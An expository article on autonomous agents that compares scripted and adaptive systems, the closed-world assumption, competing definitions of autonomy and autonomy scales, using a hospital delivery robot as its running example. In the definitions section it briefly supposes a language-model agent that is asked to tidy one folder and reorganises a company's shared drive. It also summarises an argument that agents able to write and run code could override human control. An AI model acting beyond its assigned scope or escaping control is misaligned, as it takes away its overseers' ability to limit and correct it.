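# Autonomous Agents in Open Environments: How Adaptive Systems Differ from Scripted Software

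## Agents, programs and open environments

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a thermostat, a warehouse robot, and a program that reads and answers a company's email. Scripted agents carry out steps that programmers wrote in advance, while adaptive agents work out the steps as they run and may revise the goal when circumstances change. People tend to call an agent "autonomous" when it works without step-by-step instructions, though researchers disagree about what autonomy requires. The difference between scripted and adaptive systems matters most in places that nobody can fully describe beforehand, such as a street, an inbox or a hospital.

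Suppose a hospital robot usually carries blood samples from a ward to the laboratory along one corridor. One afternoon, a maintenance crew puts a barrier across the corridor, and nobody updates the robot's map. The sample it is carrying must reach the laboratory within forty minutes to be usable. The robot's response depends on how its builders designed it.

When a scripted delivery robot meets a barrier in a corridor, it follows whatever rule its programmers wrote for obstacles, such as to stop, wait two minutes and sound a tone. If they anticipated closures and named a second corridor, the robot takes it. Otherwise it stays at the barrier until somebody comes. A robot with a map and a search procedure marks the corridor as impassable and computes another route, perhaps down one floor by the lift and up again. A robot that learned to steer from thousands of past deliveries turns a camera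 image into a steering command, which depends on the training situations the barrier resembles. It may turn round smoothly, or it may try to squeeze past if most obstacles in its training left a gap. Finally, the software might be able to reconsider the delivery itself, including whether a longer search is worth the time, whether to call a porter, and whether the sample will be too old on arrival and the robot should go back for a fresh one.

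Working hospital robots fall at different points along this range. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023) describes Moxi robots that follow programmed routes within and between a hospital's two towers. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) distinguishes guided vehicles, which may keep to a prescribed network of routes, from mobile robots that can change their local path to avoid an obstacle. Even a robot that travels by itself may need staff to load it, confirm receipt, resolve access problems and step in when a trip fails.

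### The loop of observing, deciding and acting

All the robots at the barrier run the same basic loop. The sensors deliver an observation, such as a laser scan showing something flat two metres ahead. The software selects an action, and the motors carry it out. Because the robot has moved, the next scan looks different. The loop repeats many times a second.

The environment is everything beyond the agent's sensors and motors, including walls, lifts, staff and other robots. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, treats the agent's hardware, software and knowledge as part of the agent. He also distinguishes the actions an agent chooses from events that originate outside it. For example, the robot controls its wheels but not the maintenance crew.

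A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. With o₁, …, oₜ for the observations up to time t, and aₜ for the action at that time, the policy π is a function:

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ)

The definition does not specify where the rule comes from or what form it takes. For a thermostat, one can write out the rule in full. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describe one with two internal states (off and heating) and three room conditions (cold, comfortable and hot), which makes six combinations. The thermostat heats if the room is cold, switches off if it is hot, and stays in its current state if it is comfortable. Nobody could list every case for a hospital. Poole and Mackworth point out that thirty true-or-false facts give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states, and thirty doors that may be open or shut are enough to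 produce that many. The builders of a hospital delivery robot therefore need something more compact than a table, such as rules that each cover many cases, a search procedure, or a function fitted to data.

A goal is a condition that the agent is meant to bring about or maintain. The goal "deliver the sample" ends when the sample arrives, but some goals, such as "do not hit anyone", never end. Sifakis calls these invariant. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one that it pursues as a step towards something else. For the robot, delivery is the final goal and getting through the corridor is a subgoal. The barrier blocks the subgoal but not the final goal, so a detour makes sense. Whether a goal is final depends on the agent. For the hospital, the delivery is a step towards a diagnosis, and a robot that went back for a fresh sample would be acting on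 the hospital's goal instead of its own original one.

Subgoals can also appear in the middle of a trip. In a simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a hospital robot meets two or three stretchers coming along a narrow corridor at 3.0 metres per second. The stretchers fill the usable width, so the robot cannot pass them, and if it stops, it blocks them. Its top speed is 2.85 metres per second, so it cannot keep ahead of them for long. Its remaining option is to enter a side room, wait, and then continue to its original destination. The subgoal of getting into the room did not exist when the trip began, and it lapses once the last stretcher has passed.

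Temporary goals of this sort raise the question of which constraints a subgoal inherits. A side room might be an empty office or an operating theatre, and the geometry of the problem does not distinguish between them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists this question among several that ordinary programming has no standard way to express.

### Hidden, random, changing and open

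The word "unpredictable" covers four different properties of difficult environments, and a system can handle one of them well and fail badly at another. Descriptions of these environments often use the word without specifying which property they mean.

An environment is partly hidden when an agent's sensors cannot detect its whole state. Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot, for example, cannot determine from its view down a corridor exactly where it is or who is behind the doors. Poker is also partly hidden, unlike chess. Agents usually handle this by considering several possible states and weighting each by its probability.

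An environment is random when the same action in the same state can have different results. A die is the standard example. It is also closed, because its six possible outcomes, each with probability 1/6, can all be listed in advance. A designer can therefore choose a response to each face before the first throw.

An environment can change while an agent is still computing what to do. Poole and Mackworth remark that it may not be much use to spend ten minutes working out what was the best action ten minutes ago. Their robot has to swerve around a pedestrian in time, even if a longer computation would find a better route.

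An environment is open when nobody can list its possible situations, objects and effects before the system goes into use. An inbox is open because the next message may be an invoice in an unfamiliar format, a resignation, a joke, or an instruction from a stranger posing as the boss. Streets and hospital corridors are also open. Openness does not depend on chance or change. For example, the contents of a box of uncatalogued nineteenth-century letters are fixed, but nobody can list beforehand everything a reader will find in them.

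Foster similarly calls an environment open when the agent must interpret observations and tools whose relevance and effects no complete model of the task captures. Unpredictable events alone do not make an environment open, he notes, since any system spread over several computers faces them. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot that has to serve a heated chicken burger. The robot may not know where the burger is, whether it contains chicken, or how much time the "+" button on this particular microwave adds. Its knowledge can therefore have gaps about objects, their attributes and the effects of actions. Gaps of the last kind can be awkward because the robot can press the button without knowing how much time it will add.

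Designers sometimes try to make an environment closed by ending the list with "anything else", but this catch-all entry does not supply the right response to unforeseen cases. For example, an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook suggests that a self-driving car can treat everything around it as road, another car, or something to avoid. A drifting plastic bag and a child both belong to the last category, and the category alone does not determine whether to brake hard in fast traffic.

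Builders can also change the environment. Factories do this thoroughly, and hospitals do it a little. Siwek and Świetlicka reproduce a photograph of service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut with the sign "Robot Has Priority". Reserving a corridor for robots would go further, but it would clearly inconvenience everyone else.

### The closed-world assumption

Any system that reasons from stored facts needs a convention for the facts it lacks. The most common one comes from databases, and Reiter (1977) named it the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, the system treats a basic positive statement as false if the database yields no proof of it. In Reiter's example, if an airline's records have no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities.

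The convention saves a great deal of writing because negative facts don't have to be recorded. Reiter uses a small example database with four teachers, three students and four entries for who teaches whom, which leaves eight of the twelve possible pairs unrecorded. If someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, a system that relies on strict proof returns nobody, because it cannot prove that any teacher does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers who have no entry for B, which is the answer the person wanted.

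Reiter states that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", which he thought was reasonable for most applications. It works for an airline timetable because the airline that writes the timetable also decides which flights exist. Nobody has that kind of control over a corridor. If a crew puts up a barrier without updating the robot's map, the planner assumes the corridor is free, and the error goes unnoticed until the robot arrives.

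The assumption can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose the facilities office announces that either the east corridor or the west corridor will be shut today. The database contains no proof that the east corridor is shut, so under the assumption we conclude that it is open. The same reasoning applies to the west corridor, and the two conclusions together contradict the announcement. Reiter gives the abstract form of this example and proves that a consistent database stays consistent under the assumption if each of its clauses contains at most one positive claim, whereas the announcement contains two.

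Some of the damage is easy to repair. Poole and Mackworth treat rules such as "free unless listed as shut" as defaults, conclusions that stand until a new fact overrides them. When the laser detects the barrier, the software records the corridor as shut and withdraws the earlier conclusion. This works only because the map's vocabulary already included "shut". Defaults can handle missing facts, but they can't supply missing concepts. If the crew had left wet resin on the floor and no barrier, and the designers had provided no term for the state of a floor, the software would have no way to record the problem and the planner would keep sending the robot through.

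According to *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023), robot planners are often based on the assumption anyway, so they cope poorly with unforeseen situations during execution.

Xiao and colleagues add a third value, "unknown", to true and false. Their software asks a language model what might be missing from the robot's picture of the world, and the answers can introduce new terms as well as new facts. One guess is that there may be a plate in the second fridge. The software attaches a condition for checking the guess (the robot must be at the fridge, with the door open), and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task and checks the guess along the way. The hospital robot could likewise plan with the guess that the basement passage may be open, and check it once the passage is in sight.

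This improves on treating missing information as false, but it keeps part of the closed-world assumption. The software still treats a guess as true if it has no checking condition. It also looks for gaps by comparing the goal with its records, and a goal about blood samples doesn't mention floors, so the software would probably never consider wet resin.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Every adaptive system is also a program, so programs and autonomous agents are not separate categories. The search procedure that finds the detour is ordinary code. A learned steering policy is a large set of numbers together with code that does arithmetic on them, and the numbers stay the same unless training continues during use. Foster makes the same point about the large models inside current language-based agents, each of which is a fixed function when it runs. His slogan is "a process executes a program;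 an agent pursues a goal", but he treats the distinction as a continuum. It is therefore useful to compare systems by how much of their behaviour people fixed while building them (design time) and how much the systems determine while in use (run time).

Anyone who has the scripted robot's source code can find its rule for obstacles and predict what it will do at the barrier before the trip starts. The map-searching robot has no such rule. Its detour depends on the map, the position of the barrier and the current goal, and the simplest way to find out which route it will take is to run the search. A planner without any randomness is also a fixed mapping from situations to routes, so in the mathematical sense its policy existed all along. The difference between the robots therefore has nothing to do with chance or free choice, but with who worked out the response to this barrier, and when.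 A person worked out the scripted robot's response in advance, while nobody had worked out the planner's route until its software computed it in the corridor.

The boundary between the two periods is not perfectly sharp. Poole and Mackworth distinguish the designer's work from the agent's own computation, which is "offline" when done before the agent has to act and "online" when done between observing and acting. Training a steering policy at the factory is offline work that belongs to design time. A robot that rebuilds its map every night from the day's scans is also working offline, but it is already in service and its designers may never look at the result.

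Most machines mix the two sources of behaviour. The designers of the stretcher-dodging robot supply a library of fallback manoeuvres and a rule for choosing among them in advance, but which manoeuvre the robot uses depends on the traffic in the corridor. As the robot moves, the controller simulates each manoeuvre a short way ahead, discards those that break a safety limit or leave no acceptable motor command, and favours the one that leaves the widest range of acceptable commands. Within that range, it chooses the command closest to what ordinary navigation would have produced.

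Leaving more decisions to run time does not in itself make a system better. Poole and Mackworth's example of a very specialised agent is a car-painting robot that always paints the same parts. It would not notice a different part on the line, but in a well-run factory it never has to. Fixed rules can also make decisions easier to trace, which is why Siwek and Świetlicka used explicit conditions in their dispatch controller to decide whether a person or a robot takes each delivery. They tested it in a simulation built on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Compared with an all-human roster, two robots under these rules raised the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points, and supporting the robots took 56.4 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day. Someone who knew the rules and the state of the hospital could have predicted each assignment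 without foreseeing these results, which also depended on lifts, shifts and queues.

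## What autonomy means for an artificial agent

Under one published definition, a manufacturer could correctly call all the hospital delivery robots autonomous, even the scripted one that stops at the barrier, because it travels the rest of the corridor without anyone steering it. An engineer could use another published definition to say, also correctly, that none of the robots are autonomous, because none of them decided that blood samples were worth carrying.

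Definitions of autonomy differ mainly in whether the agent has to be independent of direct human control, its designer's knowledge, the help of other agents, or the goal that people assigned to it. The word "agent" still has no standard definition either, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents*. Of the two leading developers they quote, OpenAI stresses that an agent gets tasks done independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

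### Independence from operators, designers and other agents

In an influential 1995 definition, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings describe an autonomous agent as one that works without anyone intervening directly and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Even very simple systems can meet this definition. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, points out that Jennings and Wooldridge themselves accept a simple thermostat, which switches itself between off and heating, as an autonomous agent, along with small programs that run in the background on a computer.

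Sanchis objects that such definitions apply to the whole agent. People do not control all of their internal state or even all of their actions, yet nobody concludes that they lack autonomy. He instead assesses one attribute at a time, such as mobility, and calls an agent autonomous in that respect if it can choose among several ways of using the attribute and change its choice while running. He also requires the choice to be partly random. His test program moved between Linux machines and collected the names of the people logged in. At each step, a fixed rule proposed a way of moving, and a random draw determined whether the program followed the proposal, jumped to a random machine, or ended. Sanchis argues that without the draw, the agent would be a simple program. But the draw seems to add only unpredictability. A delivery robot that tossed a coin at every junction would be harder to command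 but would have no more control over its route.

To distinguish agents from ordinary software, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because it heats the room and then measures the new temperature. A payroll program does not, because its payments do not normally come back to it as input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. Having the program start itself on the last day of each month might fix the second problem but not the first. By the same definition, a spell checker that runs over a document on request is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might well be.

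Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's "own agenda" to consist of goals that somebody else designed in, so a thermostat's agenda is whatever temperature the householder has set. They admit that calling a thermostat an agent is a little strange, and they treat this as a risk of proposing any definition. They also make agency depend on the environment, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent when the lights go out.

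In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig instead say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned. By this measure the thermostat ranks lowest, because its designer supplied the response to all six combinations of state and temperature, and a winter of use changes none of those responses. The map-searching robot ranks slightly higher because it detects the barrier itself. The robot with a learned steering policy is hard to place because its training could count either as its own experience or as an indirect way for its designers to supply their knowledge. It learned from thousands of past deliveries, but its designers chose those deliveries, and the training ended before the robot started work.

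In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) treats autonomy as a relation. Sanchis gives the later version of this idea as a triplet (X, Y, B), in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. The delivery robot may be autonomous from the porters about finding a way round the barrier, but depend on a nurse to load the sample and on the lift controller to change floors. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) call an agent that lacks autonomy in this sense "dependent". They add that joining an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by supplying powers and resources. For example, a robot might have to obey the hospital's traffic rules but be able to call the lifts in return.

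Castelfranchi also separates executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. All the definitions so far allow people to supply the goal. The sharpest disagreement is over whether a system can be autonomous at all if someone else supplies its goal.

### Who sets the goal

The most demanding definition is in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), under which a system is autonomous if it is capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A delivery robot would not qualify just by finding another corridor. It would have to be able, on its own, to switch from deliveries to other work or move to a setting it was not intended for.

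Other bodies define autonomy as the ability to pursue a goal set in advance. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, compares the competing definitions. ALFUS, a framework for unmanned systems from the US standards institute NIST, defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan and act to achieve goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. An expert forum at acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. bidt notes that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts those that fix the goal in advance. The ISO/IEC definition also leaves unclear how a machine's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building the machine.

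The ISO/IEC standard defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. "Automated" means only that the system works without human intervention under specified conditions. The standard also describes an AI system as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives". Most AI agents pursue a task that somebody gave them, so they are not autonomous by the standard's definition. The standard calls a system "heteronomous" if it operates under outside intervention, control or oversight, and a robot that staff can stop with a button would normally fit that description.

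Whether an agent is autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense depends partly on what counts as a goal. The robot that moved into a side room to let the stretchers pass had a subgoal that nobody assigned. If subgoals count, almost every planner is autonomous, and the definition excludes too little to be useful. The definition makes more sense if "goal" means final goal. (Whether an agent could ever have a reason to change its final goal is a separate problem, about second-order decisions.) The other half of the definition, "domain of use", is easier to satisfy. A language-model agent that is told to tidy one folder and goes on to reorganise the company's shared drive has more or less kept its goal, but it has left its intended domain.

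### The European Union's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act includes autonomy as one of seven elements in its definition of an "AI system", but it does not specify which systems are autonomous. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025, are the official explanation of the definition. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

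Autonomy is a necessary element, but it requires very little. A system needs only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. Software that needs a person to enter its inputs still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. An ISO/IEC note on AI systems uses nearly the same phrase as the Act, but refers to varying levels of "automation" instead of "autonomy". The two terms seem to mean much the same thing in these texts.

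Under the EU AI Act, an AI system "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment, which the European Commission interprets as self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use. Because adaptiveness is optional, a model that stops learning once it is deployed can still be an AI system.

The inference requirement excludes most ordinary software. An AI system has to infer how to generate its outputs, either through machine learning or through what the Act calls logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The definition excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's examples of excluded software include a database query for last month's customers, a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature, and a chess program that uses minimax, a method of searching ahead on the assumption that the opponent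 will always find the best reply. Yet early expert systems for medical diagnosis count as AI, even though people built them by asking doctors what they knew and encoding it, largely as rules.

Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, called this contradictory when it reviewed the draft guidelines of February 2025. The post noted that humans also define the rules of an expert system, and it found no obvious logic in which examples counted as AI. The July text keeps those examples. It also refers in passing to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", although a few pages earlier it presents diagnostic expert systems as a prominent example of AI.

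The best reply is that people write down different things for a spreadsheet and an expert system. Someone who writes a spreadsheet formula specifies the operation that produces the answer, whereas someone who writes an expert system specifies knowledge, such as which symptoms go with which disease, and an inference engine combines it to reach a conclusion about a patient nobody had in mind. On this reading, the Act excludes systems that follow rules stating what to do and includes systems that reason from knowledge. The European Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and does not claim to give an exhaustive list, so a few examples that fit poorly do not necessarily invalidate it.

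This works for the spreadsheet and the expert system, but not for the chess program. The program finds its moves by searching rather than following moves someone wrote down, and the European Commission lists search among the techniques that count. Under the guidelines, many years of established use is a sign that optimisation software does only basic data processing. Perhaps similar reasoning explains the chess example, but early expert systems are old too. Among the hospital robots, the scripted one is clearly outside the definition and the one with learned steering is clearly inside. The map-searching robot is probably inside, though its manufacturer could cite the chess program to argue otherwise.

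How much the unclear definition matters depends on how a system is used. Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act, but fines for prohibited practices run up to 7% of annual worldwide turnover. Data Protection Report advises companies to check whether their use is prohibited or high-risk before arguing about the definition. The definition matters most in fields such as credit scoring and insurance underwriting, where firms commonly use linear or logistic regression, simple statistical methods that the guidelines seem to leave out.

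### Grading the user's part

Many writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today is the car industry's, which has six levels, from zero (no automation) to five (no driver needed). *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) identifies the step from level two to level three as the important one. At level two the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road. At level three the car watches the road, and the driver only has to respond when prompted.

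A level of driving automation describes how work is divided between person and machine. A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows why the step from level two to level three matters. Uber was testing a car that was in theory level two, but its safety driver behaved as if it were level three, so nobody was doing the person's share of the work. The driver, who according to the police was most likely watching a television show, did not prevent the car from striking and killing a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was switched off and the system could not alert the driver.

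Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. Their scale is based entirely on that involvement and has five roles for the user. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same for all five roles. In each case, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

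- **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
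- **Approver.** The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it cannot continue, for example because it needs a password, or when an action is consequential enough to need a signature.
- **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Even at the top of this scale, where the user only observes, the agent is still working on the user's request, so it would not be autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense unless it could also drop that request.

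Autonomy levels and their names do not carry over from one scale to another. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale by Morris and colleagues in which level two is "consultant" and level three is "collaborator". Feng and colleagues reverse the two names because their scale describes the user's role, while the older one describes the AI's. A requirement for "level-three oversight" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the scale.

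The level is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add help step by step until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. They want outside bodies to use this evidence to issue certificates that cap an agent's autonomy and must be renewed whenever its tools or environment change. But the test seems to measure what the agent can do alone, which is capability, and they want to keep capability separate from autonomy. A poor agent that never consults anyone would fail the unaided round and receive a low level, even though its design leaves the user nothing to do.

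### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day without supervision but has access only to a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and industry texts on agentic AI and found that they do not distinguish a model's abilities from the architecture around it, and that they treat autonomy as a single quantity.

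In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn this separation into a review procedure. They rate a system's capability from C1 to C5 and the autonomy it is allowed from A1 to A5. At A1, a person calls the agent for each small task. At A2 the agent only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal with nobody approving the steps, and at A5 people set policies and the agent handles the rest. The system's capability determines the highest level of autonomy it can be given. Reviewers then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If the system is too risky even at A1, it goes back for redesign.

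Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds gaps in sensor data from oil drilling, works out their cause and starts jobs to fill them. It has capability C4 but runs at A3, because a badly chosen job can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3 but only gives advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo. Two cases from one company cannot show that reviewers elsewhere would reach the same ratings, and Zheng and colleagues leave the study of consistency to future work. Their nicknames for the levels also add to the confusion between scales, because they call level three "eyes on", while level three for cars is known as "eyes off".

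Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, instead grade agents by what they can access and change. At the lowest of their five levels of agency, a model can only reason over the text in front of it. The next levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft. The highest level adds changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment. They accept that designers can set autonomy and agency separately, but argue that not every combination is sensible, because an agent with less supervision has fewer people to catch its mistakes. A program that scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries can run with almost no supervision, since it cannot alter any official record. They also observe that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. This is a useful corrective to schemes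 that rely on approval, since authorising a mistaken payment does not make it easier to recover.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lower grades, the model only produces text or picks between two branches. Higher up it chooses tools, and above that it decides whether to continue. At the top grade, which they call "fully autonomous", it writes and runs new code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that freedom to create and run code could let a system override human control altogether. On this view, narrow permissions limit a powerful agent only to the extent that it can't get around them. A ban on "fully autonomous" agents in this sense would cover different systems from a ban on agents whose users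 only observe, because an agent that writes its own code may stop for approval at every step, while one that can't write code may run without any user involvement.

### Five systems under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The thermostat is the simple kind with two states, and the payroll program runs when a clerk starts it. Ground controllers send the spacecraft its targets, and its software searches for a sequence of commands that reaches them. The software does not learn in flight. The trained model labels X-ray images, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. The language-model agent runs in a loop to handle a company's inbox, using tools and a memory.

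| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Planning spacecraft | Trained model, frozen weights | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings: acts without direct intervention, controls its own state | Yes | Doubtful: a clerk starts each run | Yes | Doubtful: it responds only when called | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: pursues an agenda over time and affects what it senses later | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
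| Russell and Norvig: relies on its own experience more than on its designer's knowledge | No | No | Slightly: it observes but does not learn | Only if training counts as its experience | As for the trained model, plus what it reads and stores on the job |
| Castelfranchi: does not depend on another agent for a given task | For holding a temperature, not for choosing it | For the arithmetic, not for the hours worked | For ordering commands, not for choosing targets | For labelling, not for obtaining images | For choosing steps, not for passwords |
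| ISO/IEC: can modify its domain of use or goal without outside control | No | No | No | No | Usually no; yes if it can replace its task unchecked |
| ALFUS: senses, plans and acts to achieve assigned goals | No: it does not plan | No | Yes | No | Yes, if one extends the framework to software |
| acatech: reaches a predetermined goal without human control or detailed programming | No | No | Yes | Doubtful: it takes no action itself | Yes |
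| AI Act, as the European Commission reads it: is an AI system | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | No level: it contains no AI model | No level: it contains no AI model | Depends on what controllers must approve | Operator | Any of the five, by design |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, especially the doubtful ones. Franklin and Graesser count the thermostat as an autonomous agent and would not count the trained image model, while EU law covers the image model but not the thermostat. These definitions don't contradict each other, because the first concerns a system's continuing exchange with its surroundings and the second concerns how the system comes to produce its outputs.

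### Where the choice of definition matters

Whether a thermostat is autonomous depends on what the word means. Two people can agree on how it works and on everything it will do tomorrow and still disagree on this, and no measurement would settle the matter. Russell and Norvig, whom Franklin and Graesser quote, regard the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems". The difference between ISO/IEC's "automation" and the AI Act's "autonomy" is also one of wording. It is simplest to use "autonomy" on its own for the ability to act without step-by-step human intervention, and to name any stronger ability separately, such as the ability to change the goal.

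The wording of a definition can cause trouble in a legal text. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery partly as machinery whose essential safety functions all work without an operator's constant involvement. As bidt points out, a machine would then stop being autonomous when a safety function failed, although it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. Read literally, the definition would exclude a faulty machine from the rules for autonomous machinery when they were most needed.

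Other disagreements are about facts rather than terminology. For example, how people should test a robot depends on whether it can change its task. If it can only vary its route, testers can keep the delivery fixed and try many corridors, but if it can also abandon the delivery or fetch a fresh sample, they have to find out when it would do so. Testing also depends on whether a system learns in use. The European Commission notes that an adapted system may produce different results for the same inputs, so January's test results may no longer hold in June. The AI Act's definition of an "AI system" covers systems with and without this property, so a hospital that knows only that it has bought one still has to ask whether it learns in use.

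A manager who knows that an agent can issue refunds also needs to know whether it is permitted to do so without human approval, who could stop it, and whether the bank could reverse the payment. A single autonomy level can't convey all of this, and the legal duties of human oversight depend on much of this information.

Some of the hardest problems do not depend on how autonomy is defined. Chesterman argues that the word "autonomy" obscures three of them. With driverless cars, the concern is how to manage risk and assign liability. With weapons, it is whether a machine should make a decision to kill at all, which better engineering would not settle. When public authorities decide by algorithm, it is whether the decision is legitimate. Legitimacy is also a concern with very simple software. A benefits office that refuses a claim using a formula its own staff wrote has handed the decision to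 a machine, just as an office using a trained model has, although only the second office is running an AI system under EU law.

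## Fixed programs and planners

When people design a fixed program, they specify its response to every situation it can distinguish. The main kinds of fixed program are scripts, sets of condition-action rules, and feedback controllers. With a planner, people supply a model and a goal instead, and the software works out the steps.

### Scripts, rules and feedback controllers

A script is a list of steps in a fixed order. The delivery robot's script might be to leave the ward, drive 60 metres, turn left, drive 15 metres and open the hatch. A pure script uses no observations apart from a clock or a distance counter. At the barrier, the software would keep turning the wheels until the counter reached 60 metres. If the wheels had been slipping, it would then steer the robot left into a wall. Most scripts therefore include checks, such as starting a step only when a sensor confirms that the previous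 one is complete. With this check, the robot would stop at the barrier and wait indefinitely.

A condition-action rule pairs a condition with a response, such as "if something is within one metre, stop". The right response often depends on what has already happened, so programmers add a few named states and specify which events lead from one to another. The result is a finite-state machine. A small one for the robot could look like this:

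| State | Event | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Obstacle within one metre | Stop and start a timer | Waiting |
| Waiting | Obstacle gone | Drive on | Driving |
| Waiting | Two minutes have passed | Sound a tone | Calling |
| Calling | Obstacle gone | Drive on | Driving |

At the barrier, the robot goes from driving to waiting to calling, and it keeps calling until somebody clears the corridor. A programmer could add a rule that sends it to a second corridor after two minutes, and another that sends it back if the second corridor is blocked. Each rule is sensible alone, but if both corridors were blocked, the robot would shuttle between them until its battery ran down, because no state records that it has tried both.

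A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose the robot should stay 0.5 metres from the right-hand wall. If d is the measured distance in metres, the controller can set the steering angle towards the wall to

θ = k(d − 0.5)

With k at 20 degrees per metre, a robot 0.6 metres from the wall steers 2 degrees towards it, and a robot 0.4 metres from the wall steers 2 degrees away. The same formula covers every distance, so nobody has to list them. A similar controller can set the speed in proportion to the free space ahead minus half a metre. As the robot approaches the barrier, it slows smoothly and stops half a metre short. It remains there because the measured distance equals the target, which leaves no error to correct.

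Feedback controllers respond to change, but only by adjusting variables their designers chose. This one can alter only speed and steering angle, so it cannot select another corridor. Some controllers also adjust their own parameters during use, for example by lowering k on a slippery floor, but Foster notes that the structure of their control law stays fixed.

### Why the list of cases runs out

If the robot's programmers list twenty yes-or-no conditions that could affect a delivery, such as whether the corridor is clear, the lift works and the battery is more than half full, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Someone who spent a minute on each, eight hours a day, would need about 2,185 working days, or roughly nine years.

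One rule can cover many combinations, so their number is less of a problem than it looks. For example, "If the corridor is blocked, stop" covers 524,288 of them. But nobody can check every combination individually, so it is easy to miss a bad interaction, such as the one between two shut corridors.

The larger problem is that the million combinations include only conditions that somebody thought of, so they may not cover wet resin on the floor. Adding "is the floor dry?" doubles the number of combinations to 2,097,152 and still leaves out any other condition that nobody thought of.

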